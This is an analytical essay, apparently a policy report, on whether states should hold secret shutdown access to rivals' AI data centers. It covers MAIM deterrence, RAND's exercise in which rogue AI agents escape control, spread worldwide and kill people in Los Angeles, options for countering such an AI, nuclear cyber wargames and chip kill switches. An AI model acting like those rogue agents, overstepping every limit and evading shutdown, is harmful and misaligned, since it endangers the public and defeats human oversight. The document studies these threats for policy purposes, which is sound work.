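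Protecting an AI system's weights doesn't automatically protect the data center's pumps and breakers, which often run on separate systems. A state that lost its access to the cluster might target the power supply instead, where a shutdown would be more likely to affect hospitals or homes on the same lines. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centers in rural areas, away from civilians, which would reduce this danger without removing it. Another option is access that the host state knows about, such as a joint off-switch or a disabling feature in the chips.

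### Knowing when to act

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, objects that states can't watch one another's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. A state might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what is actually a national cloud computing service, or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. Chips and data centers are easiest to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed much less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work spread across many laboratories is even harder to track.

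He adds that a state monitoring a rival's progress collects much the same information as one trying to steal the rival's technology. The surveillance needed for shutdown access could therefore be mistaken for industrial espionage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic they discuss, thinks it might take only days or weeks. For the longer term, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways to verify where chips are.

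Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would spy on AI projects and misread them even without MAIM. Whether MAIM makes those mistakes worse depends on what governments would do without it. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would attack in an unstructured way, so agreed steps would be an improvement. Governments mostly reacted with restraint to Volt Typhoon and similar discoveries, which suggests that they might respond more mildly than that, though none of those cases involved a technology that a government thought could end its independence.

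Their answer also depends on states agreeing to be inspected, and MIRI argues that MAIM's way of getting them to agree is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. MIRI notes that a state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, which would amount to blackmail on a larger scale.

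The critics also doubt that anyone could draw a clear line for projects to stay behind. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing," in which a state advances by steps too small to justify a response. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming model may also get one that is better at AI research. Developers have trouble predicting these abilities, which can keep growing after training as people find new ways to use the model. A line at fully automated research would come so late that a rival might have little time to react.

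Hendrycks and Khoja reply that using a huge fleet of AI systems to engineer their own successors is a recognizable line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

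The power grid is a poor example to support MAIM. Vague threats may have deterred an attack on the grid, but they did not deter Volt Typhoon from getting into American utilities and staying there for years. If MAIM worked the same way, rivals would refrain from disabling each other's data centers but would still establish many footholds in them, and every host state would have to guess their purpose.

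The Hugging Face incident suggests that a line for emergency shutdown would be no easier to draw, because it can be hard to tell whether an AI system is under its owner's control. OpenAI's own staff looked into an alert and saw no need to halt the test. A foreign government watching from a hidden account would have had the same trouble, and it could not have asked anyone for an explanation.

### How much sabotage could achieve

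MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Attacks that damage hardware rarely reach all of it. MIRI says that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In two series of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI acknowledges that these exercises are a limited sample.

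Sulmeyer (2026) gives more general reasons for caution in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. He writes that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers have struggled to predict the results and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. AI might relieve the shortage of experts, but it is less clear that it would let an attacker predict how an unfamiliar data center will react to a command nobody has tried there.

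If sabotage only causes delay, a determined state might accept the risk. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state ends up in essentially the same position whether it gives up a project or loses it to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even then. The state would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones.

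This reply is more convincing if the goal is to slow a rival than if it is to stop one, but the objection matters less in an emergency. A state that fears domination needs to keep its rival from finishing its AI, perhaps for years, whereas a state that fears an escaped AI may only need to stop the machines for a day, if their owner then takes over and keeps the system off. Access that is too weak for MAIM could therefore be enough for an emergency shutdown. It would not be enough if the owner wanted to restart the system, because the access holder would have to shut it down repeatedly, which is the campaign of sabotage that MAIM describes.

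Wildeford and Delaney also question whether any government would dare to carry out such an attack. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think rising alarm about superintelligence will make governments bolder, and that escalating gradually would show those governments were serious. Yet they use the same kind of American nuclear threat as their example of successful deterrence. If that threat protects the American power grid from China, it should also give American data centers some protection from Chinese sabotage.

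### The danger of escalation

RAND's researchers called the threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and that its rivals' threats are self-defense. They expect norms to change once governments understand what superintelligence would mean, as opinion about nuclear deterrence changed.

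Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. That norm has since weakened, though for other reasons. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions that Iran has hit Amazon data centers with missiles. Those attacks don't show that governments would accept sabotage of an AI project in peacetime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about error. A government might wrongly believe that a rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data center, and fire on it. They repeat a warning from the history of nuclear weapons, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. They also suspect that MAIM could make a loss of control more likely, because states would want AI systems trained to prevail over an adversary, and such training might encourage the systems to seek power. But slower AI development would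 also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI, and they don't claim to know which effect is larger.

Their preferred alternative is cooperation, and they explain why with a simple game. People who favor racing think that a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign different payoffs, which take account of the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation:

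| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state holds back** | 5 | 0 |
| **A state races** | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are the state's own payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter. The state now does better by matching its rival's choice, whether that is to hold back or to race. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 5*p* and racing has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back when *p* is above one third. The exact threshold means little, but the decision depends on how much the state trusts its rival. A government that finds a rival's foothold in its best data center will probably lower its estimate of *p*, even if the rival planted the foothold out of fear of an accident.

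Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that trust without enforcement is worth little, because states probably wouldn't accept a halt unless they could detect and punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also want verification and enforcement, and they accept that deterrence could give states time to negotiate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether mutual threats would lead to an agreement or prevent one, and nobody has tried such threats with AI.

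### CNAS's proposal and how Beijing might read it

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI*. The report examines what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, existed or were close. It doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. Among other things, it recommends holding a scenario exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

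TechRadar quotes passages from the report about sabotaging the leading state's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattack. They suggest that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and call missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The lead author, Jacob Stokes, said at an online event that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays the South China Morning Post.

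CNAS recommended an exercise, not an attack, and the exercise might persuade its players that intervention was a bad idea. CNAS also recommended diplomatic channels with China on AI. Some coverage, including TechRadar's headline, left out these distinctions.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated the report as a sign of where American policy was going. It said that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, that Stokes had worked there too, and that extreme ideas could pass "through the revolving door into official policy." It also said American efforts to contain Chinese technology had slipped into "fantasies of force."

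A Global Times commentary isn't good evidence of what Chinese intelligence officers believe, because the newspaper writes for the public and has reasons to make Washington look reckless. But the officers can read the CNAS report themselves, and a careful reading wouldn't reassure them much. Although the report lists loss of control among the ways AGI could affect the balance of power, its recommendations describe intervention as a way to stop China from developing AGI. None of them concerns helping China, or anyone else, stop a system that has escaped.

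Such documents can matter a great deal to an investigator because she can learn so little about a foothold's purpose from the foothold itself. Suppose a Chinese analyst finds an American foothold in an AI data center and considers theft, sabotage and emergency shutdown as explanations. In Bayesian terms, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than another. If the foothold would look the same in all three cases, that multiplier is 1 and her odds don't change. If she had thought there was a 5% chance that such a foothold was meant for emergency shutdown, she would still think so. She would have based that estimate on past American conduct and on what Americans have said they might do.

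Americans view Chinese access in much the same way. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that a national AI project built with parts from existing supply chains would risk putting Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers, where they could be used for surveillance or sabotage. An American engineer who found such a device would be unlikely to consider that Beijing might have put it there in case the AI escaped human control.

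## Exercises on a rogue AI attack and on secret access to a rival's nuclear command

Two exercises offer some evidence of how officials would respond to a rogue AI or use secret access to a rival's network. In a RAND Corporation exercise, American players faced a rogue AI with no access to any network prepared in advance. In an academic wargame, some teams had secret access to a rival's nuclear command and had to decide whether to use it.

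### A cabinet meeting about a rogue AI

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

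The exercise begins after a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't tell who is responsible. When the committee meets again, a week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

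Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, seven of them principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run had only one official among its 12 players. RAND's observers looked for common themes in their notes and published no votes or tallies. The organizers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. The results are therefore better evidence of which ideas occur to informed Americans than of how many officials would support them.

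Before the players knew who was behind the attack, they argued about it in every run, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread. They thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation.

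If investigators found a Chinese foothold in an American data center before anybody knew about the agents, it might be the best lead available at that first meeting, and it would wrongly implicate China. The discovery could push the committee toward mobilizing in the Taiwan Strait, even if Beijing had kept the foothold for exactly this kind of emergency. RAND's scenario did not include such a discovery, but the players' reasoning suggests they might respond this way. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would move them toward more aggressive and preventive action.

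The players looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. One was to isolate data centers that might be compromised. This could cut off a foreign state's shutdown access just when that state wanted to use it.

### What the players wanted to be able to shut down

In all four runs, the players wanted to switch off particular machines instead of everything, and they doubted that the United States could do this even at home. They didn't know which systems were the most vulnerable. They would have needed help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including foreign companies, since many of the robots might be imports. Some players thought the off-switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case the attacker had compromised the software. In two runs, the players also worried about how putting switches in so many products would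 affect security and civil rights.

Once they knew about the agents, the players in every run wanted to attack them but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

Smith and colleagues record no proposal to break into foreign networks or to keep footholds there in advance, and they don't say which country the infected data center would be in. But some of the requests come close to such a proposal. A counterattack on agents that had spread worldwide would have had to reach machines abroad. Some players also wanted to capture copies of the AI for study, which would take hacking skills and might mean entering someone else's computers.

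The players mostly wanted to deal with foreign governments by talking to them. In every run, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they suggested setting up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion.

This is only weak evidence that American officials aren't interested in shutdown access. Current officials might not mention covert capabilities in front of outside analysts and a notetaker. The scenario also gave them little reason to consider shutdown access, because the agents were everywhere by the second meeting and access to any one data center would have achieved little. No one played China, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have answered a request for help or what it would have done if it found American code in its networks.

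### Three ways to act everywhere at once

A month after the exercise report, RAND published a paper on how to attack an AI that had already spread, the question the players couldn't answer. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers only methods that could reach the whole world and that the United States might use alone and at short notice. He assumes the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat. He therefore leaves out cutting power to a data center, separating networks from one another, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He also excludes physical strikes on power plants and computing sites, because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

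His most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 of them to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The data centers might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. The pulse might still disable the power grid, which people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Without warning and credible explanation, the operation would also "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike," and other nuclear powers might retaliate.

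The second option is to shut down the internet, which would slow the AI's spread but not destroy it. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- **Withdrawing routes.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the paths that traffic follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This is the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep many names working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
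- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But more than 1,000 exchange points exist, along with satellites and private lines.

Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are more promising, though still speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI. The hunter could draw on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But developers might have to give the hunter so much independence that they lost control of it too.

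Both tools would have to break into new machines and stay there. Every copy on a foreign machine would be a foothold, probably planted without the host state's permission, and there might be millions of copies. A government that found American hunting software on its military computers could not easily tell whether it was meant only for the AI. Vermeer raises the danger of retaliation mainly with the nuclear option, but a milder form of that danger would apply here too.

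Compared with these three options, secret access to one data center looks modest and inexpensive. Vermeer writes that authorities would do better to cut power to a group of data centers or a region if the problem isn't global and they can identify the targets. If a data center is abroad and its owner refuses to act, access prepared in advance may be one of the few ways to cut its power without missiles.

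The comparison makes shutdown access look better than it is, though, because Vermeer's options are meant for an AI that has already spread. At that point, a single foothold would also be of little use. His findings are a strong reason to stop a dangerous system early, but they don't show that a foreign government should do so. He concludes that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis so that each can respond quickly on its own territory. Under such a plan, the host state's own staff would cut the power.

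### What players did with secret access to a nuclear command network

Unlike the RAND players, some players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) had extensive secret access to a rival's nuclear command. The wargame was run over two years with 580 people in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about one in six had nuclear expertise, and a similar share had cyber expertise.

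Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the more severe crisis, it invades, readies its nuclear forces, and considers using them first. The teams wrote plans for each crisis. Nobody played the neighbor, so the players never found out whether their plans worked.

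The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group received an exploit, a secret way into the neighbor's nuclear command, control and communications network. It had a high probability of stopping the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons, but nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last. The second group learned that the neighbor had the same kind of exploit against them. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The researchers made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, because if a strong exploit made no difference to the players, a weaker one wouldn't either.

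| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert during the uprising | Used the exploit during the uprising | Used the exploit during the invasion | Used nuclear weapons during the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploit only** | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| **Exploit and vulnerability** | 38% | About half as often as exploit-only teams | 92% | 11% |
| **Vulnerability only** | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |
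| **Neither** | 28% | None supplied | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% and 11% are roughly six teams and three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But every team that used nuclear weapons held an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the probability of that would be well under 1%.

### Holding access and fearing it

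Having an exploit made teams bolder. In their written invasion plans, 43 teams described trying to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned to strike without it. Many players said they chose the exploit because it was covert and hard to trace, which made it less escalatory than the alternatives.

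Players also trusted their own exploit more than their briefing justified. The handouts described a team's exploit and its vulnerability to the neighbor's in nearly the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to believe in their own exploit and play down the neighbor's. During the invasion, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

Fear of the neighbor's exploit, by contrast, made many players more cautious. Teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to put their forces on alert during the invasion. About 60% of the players on those teams said during the uprising that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so during the invasion. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This is evidence against the common prediction that a state will strike first if it fears losing control of its weapons.

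The fear was still indirectly dangerous. To get around the vulnerability, some teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planned to automate the launch. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability ordered its commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the neighbor about the order. Such measures make deliberate first use less tempting, but a false alarm or a commander's mistake could then start a war.

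For AI data centers, the findings about the access holder are the more worrying. A state might acquire shutdown access only for an AI emergency and still have it when a territorial dispute broke out. Its officials could then persuade themselves, as the players did, that using the access was safer than the alternatives.

However, the 82% figure doesn't predict how often leaders would use emergency access to a rival's AI system. The players' exploit offered protection from an imminent nuclear attack, an unusually strong reason to use it. Halting a data center would offer nothing comparable unless the rival's weapons depended on it. The players also lost nothing if the exploit failed. Their belief that a hidden operation is safe probably applies better to AI systems than the 82% figure does, since any foothold is hidden.

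The findings about fear apply less well to a host state that finds an unexplained account in its data center, because the researchers told the vulnerable teams what the neighbor's access was for. But the attempts to get around the vulnerability suggest that a frightened host state might let an AI system restart itself after an outage, keep copies running at several sites, or remove the controls that let staff stop it remotely. Each of these steps would make the system harder to shut down, for its owner as well as for a foreign state.

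### When spying looks like an attack

The wargame left out the case where a state finds an intruder and has to guess its purpose. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a state that finds malware in its nuclear command network may conclude that a rival is preparing to disarm it, when the rival is only spying. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide how to respond before analysts have worked out what the malware does. Even proof that it can only copy data wouldn't reassure them until they had closed the security hole it came through.

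Acton identifies two other ways a state could wrongly believe that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces. Malware meant for conventional forces might accidentally spread to nuclear systems. The state might also blame its rival for somebody else's operation. Since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the list of possible culprits must include AI agents that no government sent.

A state could even make the mistake without finding anything, by taking an ordinary breakdown for an attack. The operators have a motive to encourage that suspicion, because they might otherwise get the blame.

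States with nuclear weapons have good defensive reasons to watch each other's nuclear forces, and Acton notes that these reasons are strongest during a crisis. Intruders are therefore likely to be most active when discovery would cause the most alarm. Similarly, if a foreign AI system was reported to be behaving strangely, the holder of shutdown access would check that its access still worked and inspect the machines while the host state's own security staff were searching them.

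Acton argues that a mistaken state might issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later. He doesn't claim that it would go straight to nuclear war. The wargame partly supports him. Some of the vulnerable teams delegated authority to launch, as he had predicted worried states might, but none struck first. His argument rests on how such networks work and how their owners behave, because no publicly known intrusion has led to the use of nuclear weapons.

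Secret access to a rival's AI data centers would cause nearly the same confusion about purpose as secret access to its nuclear command, but much less pressure to act at once. A state that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear forces may feel that it must use them within minutes, whereas a state that loses a data center for a few days can still defend itself and has time to investigate. The pressure would be greater if the data center also ran military systems, or if the government believed it was close to a decisive lead in AI.

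### How far the record of restraint applies

Schneider and colleagues cite a growing body of case studies, experiments and wargames that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. This is consistent with Jon Lindsay's point that states have responded to intrusions with restraint, and with the muted reaction to Volt Typhoon. In *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, Lonergan attributes this pattern partly to secrecy, because an operation a government can plausibly deny gives leaders on both sides time to calm down. Like Lindsay, Lonergan also points to the intelligence leaders would risk losing by attacking.

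How people respond in such studies can depend on the method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a wargame with a survey experiment on a different subject, nuclear weapons tailored for particular uses. In the survey, these weapons appeared to make escalation more likely, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. Survey answers about a foreign foothold might likewise differ from what a committee would decide after arguing for an hour, though nobody has established in which direction.

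The evidence of restraint can be reconciled with the nuclear wargame because it mostly concerns targeted states, and the vulnerable teams in the wargame were restrained too. The teams that escalated were those with access. If AI data centers are similar, a host state that finds a foothold will probably not do anything drastic, and the greater danger is that the state with access will use it in a crisis because it seems low-risk.

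The record should not be relied on too heavily, for two reasons. Sulmeyer expects AI to expand what cyber operations can achieve, and governments that stayed calm about limited operations may not do so about more destructive ones. Lonergan also makes an exception for a narrow set of conditions, above all threats to nuclear command networks, where an operation might escalate a conflict by mistake. An AI data center could fall under this exception, depending on what else runs there.

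In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that too much of the writing about cyber operations and nuclear weapons relies on unfounded guesses about what such operations can do and how leaders would react, and that scholars have neglected how the networks are built. In her view, a network that depends on a few central points is efficient but gives states a reason to escalate deliberately. Accidents and misreadings become more likely when nuclear systems share networks with conventional or civilian ones, or when the networks are very complex. She considers attacks that undermine leaders' trust in their data the most dangerous.

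Her argument is about nuclear forces, but a country that runs its best AI at one or two sites has also concentrated much of its capability. If the armed forces rent computing power in the same buildings, an emergency shutdown would hit them too, and the host state could mistake it for the start of a war. An intruder in the software that manages the machines might also be able to falsify the readings staff use to monitor the AI. Someone who only wanted to switch the AI off would not need to do that, but a host state that found the intruder could no longer be sure its own reports about the AI were true.

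Schneider and colleagues recommend designing nuclear command systems with fewer central hubs and more alternative paths, so that a rival has less confidence in its exploits and less reason to use them. The same design would protect an AI data center from sabotage, but no one, including the owner, could then rely on a single command to stop the system.

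## Remote disabling built into AI chips: the dispute over Nvidia's H20

A state whose companies make AI chips may be able to stop an AI system abroad without breaking into anything, because the maker could build a disabling feature into every chip and tell the buyer about it. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that run advanced AI, so the United States is best placed to do this. In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator accused Nvidia of having already built such a feature into a chip called the H20.

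### Locating a chip, licensing it and switching it off

The public argument often mixes up location verification, expiring licenses and remote disabling, which do different things.

Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond the round trip takes. Suppose a company says a chip is in Singapore when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. The exchange with a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, while a chip in the same city as the server could reply in one or two. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but they can't make it look nearer unless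 they copy the key.

Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up that located an Nvidia H100 chip to within 500 kilometers in a test with Google's data centers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles. That accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

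A chip with an expiring digital license works normally only while the license is valid, and it slows down or stops if the maker doesn't renew the license. An American lawmaker proposed something similar in 2025. The proposal combined location checks with "boot restrictions," according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, presumably so that a smuggled chip would not start.

Remote disabling is a command that stops a chip that would otherwise keep running.

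| Feature | What happens if someone cuts the chip off from the internet | Use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| **Location verification by ping** | The check fails, and the chip keeps running. | Helps find the machines but can't stop them |
| **Expiring license** | The chip stops when its license runs out. | Reliable but slow, unless licenses are very short |
| **Remote disabling** | The command never arrives, and the chip keeps running. | Fast, if the chip is still connected |

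If licenses last 30 days and an emergency comes at a random moment, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the maker stops renewing its license. To guarantee a stop within six hours, the maker would have to issue licenses lasting six hours or less, and every chip would need at least four renewals a day. A failure of the licensing server could then halt data centers around the world that were working normally, all within six hours.

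### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the best-known American bill on the subject, is about smuggling rather than AI emergencies. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls.

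Later versions are looser. Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defense bill in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism for showing whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism could be a ping, an inspection of the data center, or a regular statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. The amendment doesn't require expiring licenses or remote disabling, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

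The most natural reading of the Chip Security Act is that it neither requires nor bans kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* tells critics that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The clause behind that claim provides only that the Act may not be read as directing the commerce secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. Another clause preserves the secretary's other powers under export law. The secretary could also require "enhanced" mechanisms some years later, after a study of their costs and risks.

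The bill's history gives a little more reason for suspicion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the original bill ordered a study of ways to degrade or disable chips. FDD Action, which supports the bill, praised the version taken up by the House Foreign Affairs Committee for ensuring that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function (*Action Alert*, 2026). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described the committee's version as light regulation that made neither location-tracking technology nor remote disabling compulsory.

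The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to Huizenga's announcement, *UNANIMOUS*. Supporters then worked to attach the Act to the annual defense bill. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to put it in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed little. The Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

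### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 to sell to Chinese customers within American limits on chip exports. The proposals for location checks and boot restrictions appeared in Washington in spring 2025. That summer the United States lifted restrictions on selling the H20, and China's cyberspace regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

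The regulator announced the meeting at the end of July. According to the news report *Nvidia warns of disaster*, it cited "serious security issues" and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely.

The claim about tracking had some basis. Kellerman writes that Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can collect and transmit location data, and the start-up's experiment used only products that anyone could buy. As evidence for remote shutdown, the regulator cited what American experts had supposedly revealed. Some Americans had recommended such a feature, but that doesn't show that Nvidia had adopted it.

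Nvidia answered on August 5 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that the company's chips did not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. The second claim was directed at "pundits and policymakers" who wanted the US government to require such controls, which he compared to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

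A buyer cannot easily check a denial of this kind. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a maker that supplies its software may be able to add a function later. The host state would have to take Nvidia's word about the H20, much as it would have to take an access holder's word about a foothold.

It is unclear how many H20 sales Nvidia lost because of the summons, partly because American policy also kept changing. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China and told investors not to expect revenue from the country,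 although Eastland reports that it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. American permission was evidently not enough to produce H200 sales, but these figures can't show whether fear of a hidden switch played a part.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers install the tool on their own machines. It estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software is open source, only reads data and sends it to Nvidia,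 and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins.

Nvidia may have thought for some time that tracking was possible. Its trade association told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's requirements were "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

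Chinese officials could cite the new requirement as proof that they had been right sixteen months earlier about tracking. The requirement doesn't support their claim about remote shutdown, since a tool that only reads data can't stop a chip.

### Did Beijing mean it?

Beijing also wants Chinese companies to replace Nvidia, and the complaint about backdoors may have been a convenient way to help them. The timing fits this explanation, since the regulator acted just after Washington made the H20 available again, when Chinese chipmakers were about to face more competition. Analysts at SentinelOne had already suspected a similar motive behind one of the Chinese reports on Volt Typhoon.

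The $2.4 billion of continuing sales is some evidence that China's fear was not sincere, since a government convinced that Washington could switch off any Nvidia chip would presumably want none of them. But it might allow them in unimportant places and keep them out of the data centers it depends on, and the sales total doesn't show where the chips went.

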